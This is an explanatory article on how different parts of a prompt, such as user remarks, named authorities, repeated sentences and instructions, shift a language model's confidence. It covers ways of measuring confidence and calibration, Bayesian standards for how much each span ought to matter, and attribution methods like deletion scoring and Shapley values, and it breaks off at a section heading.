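# Which parts of a prompt make a language model confident, and should they

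## What confidence means and how it is measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to that answer being right. A doctor or a programmer, for example, can use this number to decide which answers to act on and which to check. Confidence depends on what the model learned in training and on the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers, including instructions, the question, documents, the user's remarks and the model's own earlier output.

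Take a multiple-choice question. Which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature: (A) tin, (B) lead, (C) zinc or (D) aluminium? The right answer is tin, at 232 °C; lead melts at 327 °C. The question can reach a model in several forms:

- alone;
- after a page from a materials handbook that lists the four melting points;
- with the remark "I think it's B";
- with the sentence "Professor Harris, a metallurgist, says it's lead".

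Suppose the model's confidence in tin is 70% on the bare question, 97% with the handbook page, 50% with the user's remark and 40% with the professor's view. The rise with the handbook page is justified, since the page contains the answer. The user's remark may deserve some weight too, because people who volunteer an answer often have a reason for it, but the percentages don't show whether a 20-point drop is too much. Researchers study these effects by changing one span at a time. A span is any stretch of the context, such as a word, a sentence or a document. They have varied evidence, users' opinions, named authorities, majority views, repeated sentences, instructions, irrelevant text and the model's own earlier answer.

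### Reading confidence from a model

Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model already computes. If it assigns 0.70 to the letter A as the next token, its token confidence in that answer is 70%. Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, used the geometric mean. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.71, whereas their plain product is 0.36 and shrinks with every added token. Measuring token confidence requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold. In the study, they were available for Meta's Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

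Token confidence measures the probability of a string, which is not quite the probability of a fact. If a model splits its probability between "tin", "Sn" and "the answer is tin", each string looks doubtful although all three agree. The error can also run the other way. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the final letter usually follows from the last line of that reasoning, so its probability can sit near 1 even where the reasoning went wrong. (The wording of the prompt that collects the reading shifts it as well.)

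Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is what the model outputs when asked how sure it is. A typical prompt, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), shows the model a question, four options and its own previous answer, and asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), without any reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method needs only one response and no access to the model's internals.

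The weakness is that the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". This argument rests on how models learn and leaves open whether some internal estimate lies behind the number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the numbers were inconsistent when models gave a separate confidence for each of four mutually exclusive options. The four should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the method.

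A model's stated confidence also depends on the format in which it is asked to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number. When picking a number, it tended to choose 5, which stood for "certain". Anyone comparing two experiments on stated confidence therefore has to check that both asked for it in the same way.

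The remaining measure is agreement among repeated samples. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven answers are tin, the measured confidence is 70%. This works on any chatbot, but it takes ten times as many queries, and free-text answers need a rule for deciding which ones count as the same. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so perfect agreement can occur on a wrong answer. If the true rate is 70%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. At around that rate, each of two prompts needs roughly 170 samples before a 10-point difference between them is two standard errors from zero.

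These readings can differ widely on the same questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. It stayed above both in every model when the researchers reworded the request. The gaps were widest where accuracy was low and the model spread its probability over many first tokens but still stated high confidence. A report that a user's remark "raised the model's confidence" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which reading rose.

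### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 20 points |

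Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group. For two groups of equal size with gaps of 0.10 and 0.20, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that put 50% on everything would score 0.25.

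AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

If the model instead puts 60% confidence on all ten answers, ECE drops to zero, because six of the ten are right. But its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC falls to 0.5 and the Brier score worsens to 0.24. Wang and colleagues report AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

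The same split appears in real data. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions about obscure facts. When it answered nearly all of them, 53% of its answers were wrong. When the researchers kept only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence, the error rate fell to 32%, so stated confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. A longer prompt that announced rewards and penalties and urged truthfulness and humility improved calibration, with ECE over all questions falling from 0.172 to 0.104. But selecting answers by confidence worked slightly less well with this prompt, as the error rate with the same share of answers kept rose to 35.5%.

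Brier published his score in 1950, and Guo and colleagues applied calibration error to modern neural networks in 2017. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues had shown by 2023 that the stated confidence of chat-trained models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high.

### Calibration and responsiveness

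All of these scores are averages over many questions. Responsiveness concerns a single question and a single change to its context. A model is responsive if adding or removing a span moves its confidence in the right direction and by the right amount, because of the evidence the span provides. A model can have an ECE of zero and still fail this test.

Take 80 questions. A model gets 40 easy ones right 90% of the time and 40 hard ones right 50% of the time, and its confidence is 90% on the first lot and 50% on the other. Its ECE is zero. Then a user who knows nothing about the subject tosses a coin for each question and, depending on the toss, agrees or disagrees with the model's answer. The model keeps every answer, but its confidence now looks like this:

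| Questions | User's remark | Right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | agrees | 18 | 90% |
| 20 easy | disagrees | 18 | 70% |
| 20 hard | agrees | 10 | 70% |
| 20 hard | disagrees | 10 | 50% |

Forty answers now have 70% confidence, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The other two groups match as well, so ECE is still zero. But a coin toss has moved the model's confidence by 20 points on half of the questions. The grouping hides this because it pools easy questions on which confidence is too low with hard ones on which it is too high. The Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.19 and AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.68, but neither change shows that the remark is the cause.

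Splitting the answers by remark would reveal the problem. Average confidence is 80% when the user agrees and 60% when the user disagrees, while accuracy is 70% in both cases. This check only works if the researcher already suspects the remark. A more direct test is to ask the model the same question with and without the remark and compare its confidence. A model can also be badly calibrated but respond correctly to the remark. If its confidence is 10 points too high on every question, with or without the remark, it correctly gives the coin toss no weight.

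### A shift in confidence and a changed answer

Many experiments record only whether the answer changes, usually as the switch rate, which is the share of questions on which a model drops its first answer after a new claim. The switch rate is easy to collect but can mislead about the size of an effect. Suppose a model gives tin 52% and lead 44%, and the remark "I think it's B" moves five points from tin to lead. The answer flips, because lead is now ahead by 49% to 47%. On another question, the same remark cuts the first answer from 98% to 60%, a far larger effect that the switch rate misses because the answer stays the same.

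Measuring only the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives can hide a change of answer. In the tin example, that confidence falls only from 52% to 49%, but the 52% is for tin, before the remark, and the 49% is for lead, after it. Researchers can avoid this by tracking the same option through both prompts. This is simple with token probabilities. With stated confidence, they have to ask about each option separately, and the answers then add up to far more than 100%.

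A model's answer can also change by chance. If it answers "tin" in 70% of samples and "lead" in 30%, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time. A switch rate should be reported alongside this baseline rate of disagreement.

### Where current models stand

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the firm's benchmark, which measures factual recall and lets a model decline to answer. Each model gets 3,000 open-answer questions, once each, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

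The rates reported in late 2026 range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate therefore rose with a new release, only months after Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

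A more accurate model does not necessarily guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% guessing rate applies to the remaining 42%, so it gives fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark's page, 68%, but a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) of only 46. It therefore gives about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is a guessing rate near 70%.

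A high guessing rate does not prove that a model's confidence is inflated, however, because guessing also depends on how wrong answers are scored. Zong and colleagues announced a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". With those scores, answering is the better choice only when confidence is above 70%. Ordinary marking scores a wrong answer no lower than a blank, so it favours answering however low the confidence. A model trained towards always answering may therefore guess often even though its token confidence is suitably low.

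A more specific problem with stated confidence is that it clusters at high values. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites tests in which small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three small open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values.

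They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE improved but AUROC did not, because the model shifted its output among a few values it used often without learning to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. This kind of training updates the model only on confidence values it happens to output, in proportion to how often it outputs them. A model that outputs "30%" once in a thousand responses is barely trained to use it, even where 30% would be correct. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly over the full range of confidence values, the same training improved both ECE and AUROC.

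When a model's stated confidence values cluster, they are less useful for measuring how a prompt affects its confidence. If a model states 95% for almost every question, a user's remark can lower its token confidence by ten points without changing the stated figure.

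## How far each part of a prompt ought to move confidence

Whether a user's remark should lower a model's confidence by 20 points depends on how often people who make such remarks are right. The drop should be larger if they are nearly always right, and there should be none if they pick an option at random. Bayes' rule gives the change in confidence that a piece of evidence justifies, based on its reliability.

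### Bayes' rule with one adviser

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a confidence of 0.75 means odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

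odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model's confidence in B is 0.75. An adviser who is right 70% of the time on such questions says A. The adviser would say A with probability 0.3 if B were right and 0.7 if A were right, so the likelihood ratio for B is 3/7. This lowers the odds on B from 3 to 9/7, which is a confidence of 9/16, or about 0.56.

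So the model should lose 19 points of confidence and keep its answer. With two options, a single adviser should reverse the answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence.

If the adviser's sentence then appears again, word for word, confidence should stay at 0.56. People are as likely to paste a sentence twice when it is false as when it is true, so the likelihood ratio of the copy is 1. But if a second adviser says A, is also right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first, the odds on B fall to 9/7 × 3/7 = 27/49. Confidence in B is now about 0.36, and the model should switch to A.

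Because evidence multiplies odds, equal changes in percentage points can represent different amounts of evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), a measure of how far models go along with users, uses the logarithm of the odds for this reason. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 5.2. The adviser who moves a model from 0.75 to 0.56 should move a model at 0.99 only to 0.977.

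Using the adviser's 70% accuracy also assumes that it holds on questions where the model leans towards B. It may not if the adviser and the model learned the same misconceptions from the same textbooks. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of options and how mistakes are spread among them. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the adviser says A only 10% of the time when B is right, so the claim favours A over B by 7 to 1. If A is a popular misconception that attracts every mistake, the ratio drops back to 7 to 3. A claim is therefore weaker evidence for an answer that people often give by mistake, such as the most tempting wrong option, which a researcher might pick for an experiment.

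### The average of the possible later confidences

Before the adviser speaks, the model can calculate that the adviser will say A with probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40 and B with probability 0.60.

| Adviser says | Probability | Confidence in B afterwards | Probability × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5625 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.525 |

The last column adds up to 0.75, which is the model's present confidence. Whenever a model weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, its expected confidence after seeing the evidence equals its confidence before, which mathematicians call the martingale property. If the evidence could be expected to lower the model's confidence on average, that confidence should already have been lower.

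A model might correctly raise its confidence to 0.875 when the adviser agrees but lower it to 0.40 when the adviser disagrees. Its average confidence after consulting the adviser would then be 0.685, which is 6.5 percentage points lower than before, although B is still right 75% of the time.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because the test detects only updates that lean predictably in one direction. It misses models that ignore useful evidence or treat noise as evidence. A model that ignores the adviser passes because its confidence stays at 0.75 whatever the adviser says. A model whose confidence moves to 0.65 or 0.85 on a fair coin toss also passes, because the average is still 0.75.

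He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned the condition into a statistical test in *Martingale Score*. They measured a model's belief before and after a stretch of reasoning, using a second model to read the reasoning and score the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the starting belief. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which they call belief entrenchment.

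The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and on whether a conference would accept a paper. At a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts 10 points higher gains an extra point at each reasoning step. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt, averaging 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly lowered the slope, which averaged 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no system prompt. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero.

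A positive slope can occur even as a model's confidence becomes more accurate. For example, a model might start at 0.6 on answers that are right 80% of the time and reason its way up to 0.8. In forecasting, however, larger slopes were associated with worse Brier scores, and a slope of just 0.04 was associated with forecasts that scored worse than a constant 50%. He et al. did not establish that link for the conference papers. They also studied only how models responded to their own reasoning, and left responses to new outside evidence for later work.

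Noise in the measurements can also make a model seem to be taking back an over-reaction, because a reading that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied the slope test to AI agents, corrects for this by using the belief from one step earlier as a statistical stand-in for the current one. It adds a test named after the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. In the adviser example, the average squared change in confidence p is 0.023, which equals the average fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. If a model's confidence regularly swings from 0.5 to 0.9 and back, it moves a lot with no net fall in uncertainty.

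No language model should be expected to pass such tests exactly. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), an early study of this kind, notes that nothing in the design of these models enforces the martingale property. It therefore looked for violations larger than the error expected of any approximation, and used short sequences with outliers removed. A paper by He and colleagues cites it as refuting the hypothesis that models learn from their context in a Bayesian way.

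### What the parts of a prompt are worth

**Users' assertions.** An unsupported opinion from a user is usually weak evidence, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, but it should still affect the model's confidence. If users who volunteer an answer are right 55% of the time on two-option questions, confidence in B should fall from 0.75 to 0.71 when a user says A. A model that stays at 0.75 is 0.04 too high, and one that falls to 0.50 is 0.21 too low. Ignoring the user is the smaller mistake here, but it becomes the larger one if users are well enough informed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that ways of making models defer less to users also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

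The user is the best source on some subjects. When someone describes a rash, an error message or a dislike of aisle seats, the model has no other way of knowing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* makes a similar point about friends, who are very reliable about their own taste in music but often less reliable about politics.

A user may also give a reason, which can carry weight whoever gives it. A valid proof, for example, is still valid when it comes from someone untrustworthy. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation from others, distinguishes vigilance towards the source of a claim from vigilance towards its content.

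**Named authorities.** An authority's title should raise a model's confidence only as far as it predicts accuracy on the question asked. Sperber and colleagues say a reliable informant must be competent and must intend to share what they know. Their example is Joan, an expert on Japanese prints whose word is weaker evidence when she is selling one. If she would praise the print whether or not it was good, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and her praise should barely change the buyer's confidence.

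An authority cited in a prompt is often just a name that someone has typed, so the attribution may be false. If a professor who is right 90% of the time says A, confidence in B should fall from 0.75 to 0.25. But if one in five such attributions is invented, and the invented ones favour A and B equally often, it should fall only to 0.40. Each further retelling weakens the evidence more, as Sperber and colleagues point out for rumours and traditions.

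**Copies and partly dependent sources.** An adviser can be partly independent of another. Suppose a second adviser repeats the first adviser's answer half the time and otherwise forms a separate view that is right 70% of the time. If the first adviser says A, the second also says A with probability 0.85 when A is right and 0.65 when B is right. The second adviser's agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favour of A, compared with 2.3 for an independent adviser.

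| Added after the first adviser has said A | Likelihood ratio for A | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.56 |
| The same sentence again | 1 | 0.56 |
| A second adviser who copies half the time says A | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| An independent second adviser says A | 2.3 | 0.36 |

Sperber and colleagues argue that wide acceptance is a reason to believe something only if people came to believe it independently, and that ideas often spread because they are already widespread. A hundred web pages that rewrite one press release provide little more evidence than the press release itself.

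However, a system that answers from retrieved documents shouldn't delete every duplicate. In *Whose Facts Win?*, a study of conflicting sources, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) warn against removing repeated information without considering its source. If two laboratories report the same melting point from separate measurements, the second report deserves its full weight. A deliberate repeat can also carry a little information. A user who restates a claim after reading the counterargument has shown that it did not persuade them.

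**Layout and instructions.** Bold type, a table or first place in a list should change confidence only if it correlates with quality. Sperber and colleagues observe that a high Google rank suggests a page is relevant and reliable, because the ranking draws on links from other sites. If a system lists documents by such a ranking, the first deserves a little extra trust. If it shuffles them, position should not affect trust. The instruction "be confident" has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every option, so it should not change confidence in any of them. But "this is a trick question" may be informative, since it suggests that the obvious option is wrong.

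**A model's own earlier answer** should not change its confidence unless the answer rests on work that is no longer in the context, such as a long calculation or the results of a search. If a model put 0.75 on B and answered B, the appearance of that answer in its context is not new evidence, because the answer came from the same knowledge as the 0.75. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to this case, which means that as a model reads a growing list of its own answers to a question, its belief should not drift systematically in any direction.

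### Judging an update by the support available

When the adviser says A, B is still right 56% of the time, so the correct update moves the model away from the truth more often than towards it. The update is still worth making because the gains when A is right outweigh the losses when B is right. Lowering confidence in B from 0.75 to 0.56 in these cases improves the model's average Brier score from 0.281 to 0.246.

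A change in confidence should be judged by whether the support available at the time justified it. Shapira and colleagues argue for this because a model does not have the correct answer to check against, and because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong option and a baseless claim is sometimes true. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports them. Rebecca, a reliable speaker, reports heavy traffic on one road, and Umar, an unreliable one, reports that another is clear. The listener cannot tell which speaker is reliable, so it would be odd to call the listener justified in believing Rebecca but unjustified in believing Umar.

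If every suggestion in a test is wrong and every loss of confidence counts as a failure, a model that ignores every suggestion gets the best score. By including correct suggestions too, researchers can distinguish a model that judges suggestions well from one that ignores them all. Even then, a single loss of confidence is a mistake only if it is larger than the suggestion warranted.

### When the likelihood ratio is unknown

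In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows that the adviser is right 70% of the time. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this. They use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update is warranted, and don't assume that models follow it.

The standard can still be applied in many cases. Some likelihood ratios are known exactly, such as those of a verbatim copy and a coin toss, which are both 1. Others can be ranked, since an independent source should move confidence at least as much as a partly dependent one of the same accuracy. A rough range can also be enough. If the adviser is right between 60% and 80% of the time, confidence in B should fall to between 0.67 and 0.43, so a model that falls to 0.20 has over-reacted at any accuracy in that range. Researchers can also state the accuracy in the prompt, as Shapira and colleagues did in one experiment by telling models how often a source had been correct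 before.

The likelihoods can also come from the model itself. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ask a model how confident it is in an outcome, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, and how confident it is after seeing the evidence. Suppose a model's confidence in B is 0.75, and it puts the chance of an adviser saying A at 0.3 if B is right and 0.7 if A is right. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to about 0.56 when the adviser says A. If it falls to 0.40, it is 16 points too low by the model's own figures. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it also works on moral and cultural questions. By this measure, some models update too much and others too little.

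A consistent model can still be too trusting, though. If it rated every user as almost infallible, it could pass the test while believing nearly anything users said. The method also relies on stated probabilities, which are often inconsistent with one another.

Schuster and colleagues object that no ranking of sources holds everywhere, including the one they found in models, which tended to favour governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that marginalised people can be more credible than the official view.

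Bayes' rule uses a likelihood ratio for each source on a particular topic in particular circumstances, so it needs no general ranking of sources. Sperber and colleagues think people should allocate trust in the same way, but they add that such precision takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. A fixed ranking is a similar shortcut, and whether it is a good one depends on how accurate the sources are.

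### Trust in unknown speakers

A model often knows nothing about the speaker. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a listener should do in that case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable before believing them, while non-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. In terms of odds, the two sides disagree largely about whether the likelihood ratio should start close to 1 or well above it.

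Non-reductionists can point to a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel and seems justified in believing the reply. Reductionists can point to someone who believes an anonymous blogger just because they have no reason for doubt, and who seems gullible. The cases differ because the listener knows that people who give directions usually know the area and have little to gain from lying, whereas anyone can publish a blog. A listener can use this kind of knowledge to roughly estimate a likelihood ratio for an unknown speaker, and a language model has plenty of it from its training.

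Sperber and colleagues also take a middle position. In their account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with trusting people most of the time. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people rely on one another not to collide because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners check. If so, a speaker's reliability depends partly on the audience. A model that believed whatever appeared in its context would give people a reason to put false claims there, which would lower the likelihood ratio of claims found there.

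A claim should have the same effect on a model's confidence whether a user addresses it to the model or the model finds it in a pasted transcript, provided the speaker is equally reliable in both settings. The assurance view, held by some philosophers, implies otherwise. It denies that testimony works as evidence and holds that a speaker who tells someone something personally guarantees it, and that this guarantee justifies belief. This would give the person asking a model a question more influence than their accuracy warrants. In the standard reply, Evelyn overhears a friend tell you that an ice cream shop is open. She has the same background knowledge as you and received no guarantee, yet her belief seems as well founded as yours. The same reasoning applies to a model that reads a claim in a transcript.

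Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise should get, and suggest that this depends on the role people want the system to play and on the stakes. If a mistake would be serious, a model should need more confidence before it answers, or should check first, but the stakes do not change how probable the answer is.

### Claims that set the terms of a conversation

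A user's claim can also be a premise to go along with rather than evidence. *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a university colleague who apologises because "my car wouldn't start this morning". Nobody had established that the colleague owned a car, and many academics in big European cities don't. Listeners normally accept such a premise without asking for proof, and a model that disputed every one would be tiresome to use. If a novelist asks for a scene in a foundry where lead melts before tin, the model should write it.

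Going along with a premise does not require believing it. Sperber and colleagues argue that understanding a speaker requires tentatively trusting them, but not accepting what they say. The model can write the novelist's scene and still be as confident in tin as before when asked which metal melts first. Bayes' rule applies to that confidence but doesn't limit what a model may write.

Requests that rest on a false premise but aren't fiction are harder. If a user wants a note telling a workshop that lead melts before tin, the model should correct the mistake, because someone may set a furnace by it. Botas and colleagues distinguish these requests by whether the truth of the premise matters, for example because the user's goals depend on it. In their tests of instructions, they kept a prompt only if two AI judges were each at least 90% certain that the truth of the premise mattered. This excludes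 the doubtful cases, where a model has to decide for itself whether the user wants the premise checked.

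## Methods for tracing confidence to parts of a prompt

Bayes' rule gives the effect a span should have on confidence, and attribution methods estimate its actual effect by scoring how much each span contributes to a model's output. Researchers developed most of these methods before chatbots existed, to explain why a classifier chose a label, and later used them to explain how confident a model was.

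### Choosing a target

Every attribution has a target, which is the number whose changes it explains. The most common target is the probability of a particular answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a paper on estimating confidence, gives the formula for an answer that follows a stretch of reasoning:

confidence = P(a₁ | x, r) × P(a₂ | x, r, a₁) × P(a₃ | x, r, a₁, a₂) × …

Deleting a span from the prompt can understate its effect on the model's confidence in its answer if the original reasoning is kept. For example, if the reasoning contains "the handbook gives 232 °C for tin", deleting the handbook page barely changes the confidence, because the reasoning still contains the page's main fact. To measure the page's full effect, the researcher has to let the model reason again without it, several times because the reasoning varies between runs.

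Another target is the spread of probability over all the answers, usually measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and 2 bits when four answers share it equally.

The third target is stated confidence, which is awkward to work with because it changes in jumps and often doesn't change at all. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence more accurately, uses the probability that a model assigns to each number from 0 to 100 just before it states one. The average of those numbers, weighted by probability, would be a smoother target. If a model puts 0.60 on "95" and 0.40 on "80", the average is 89. If deleting a span changes the split to 0.52 and 0.48, the average falls to 87.8, although "95" is still the likeliest output.

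The same span can score differently on each target. Suppose a model gives tin a probability of 70%, and lead, zinc and aluminium 10% each. The user then adds "I've ruled out zinc and aluminium", and the model raises lead to 30%, drops zinc and aluminium to zero, and leaves tin at 70%.

| Target | Without the remark | With the remark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of tin | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
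| Entropy | 1.36 bits | 0.88 bits | −0.48 bits |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The remark removed about a third of the model's uncertainty without changing its confidence in tin, so researchers need to specify which quantity they are attributing. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether token or stated confidence looks better can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

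### Deleting one span at a time

The simplest method is to delete a span and run the model again. If c is the target, then:

score of span i = c(whole prompt) − c(prompt without span i)

If a model's confidence in the answer "tin" is 50% with a user's remark in the prompt and 70% without it, the remark scores −20 points. Scoring every span in a prompt with n spans takes n + 1 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each span removed.

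In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) used this score to find the words that lowered the confidence of BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models trained to classify text. They first calibrated the models so that a label's probability was a fair measure of confidence. In one example, a model correctly labelled a text as positive with 69% confidence. Deleting the words "dreadful" and "hard" raised this to 93%. Negations such as "not" and "no" also tended to lower confidence, though they were not among the words that most supported a label.

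Deleting one span at a time misses the effect of spans that contain the same information. Suppose confidence in an answer is 0.5 with neither of two passages and 0.9 with either or both. Deleting just one passage leaves confidence at 0.9, so each passage scores 0. These scores are correct for deleting either passage alone, but they miss the 0.4 drop in confidence from deleting both. The problem is common, since a prompt may repeat a claim or include several documents that contain the same fact.

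### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Applied to a prompt, the method adds the spans one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the target. A span's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

In the two-passage example, the first passage arrives first in half of the orders and raises confidence by 0.4. In the other half it arrives second and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. The second passage also gets 0.2, and together they account for the whole rise. The general formula is:

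φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S and i) − c(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of spans that excludes span i, and |S| is the number of spans in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the spans in which exactly the spans in S come before i.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains that this formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total change, spans with interchangeable effects get equal scores, a span that never changes anything gets zero, and a span's score for the sum of two targets is the sum of its scores for each.

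A prompt with n spans has 2ⁿ sets to test. Sarpong and Commey call this computation generally infeasible for more than 20 spans, so researchers test a sample of the sets. Chen and colleagues used 200 random subsets for each word, which was better overall at finding confidence-lowering words than deleting single words.

Shapley values also conceal how spans work together. Compare the first example with one in which each passage contains half of the necessary information:

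| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Deletion score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both passages are necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows. A separate interaction term tells the cases apart:

interaction = c(both) − c(first only) − c(second only) + c(neither)

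It is −0.4 when the passages duplicate each other and +0.4 when they complete each other.

### A linear model fitted to random deletions

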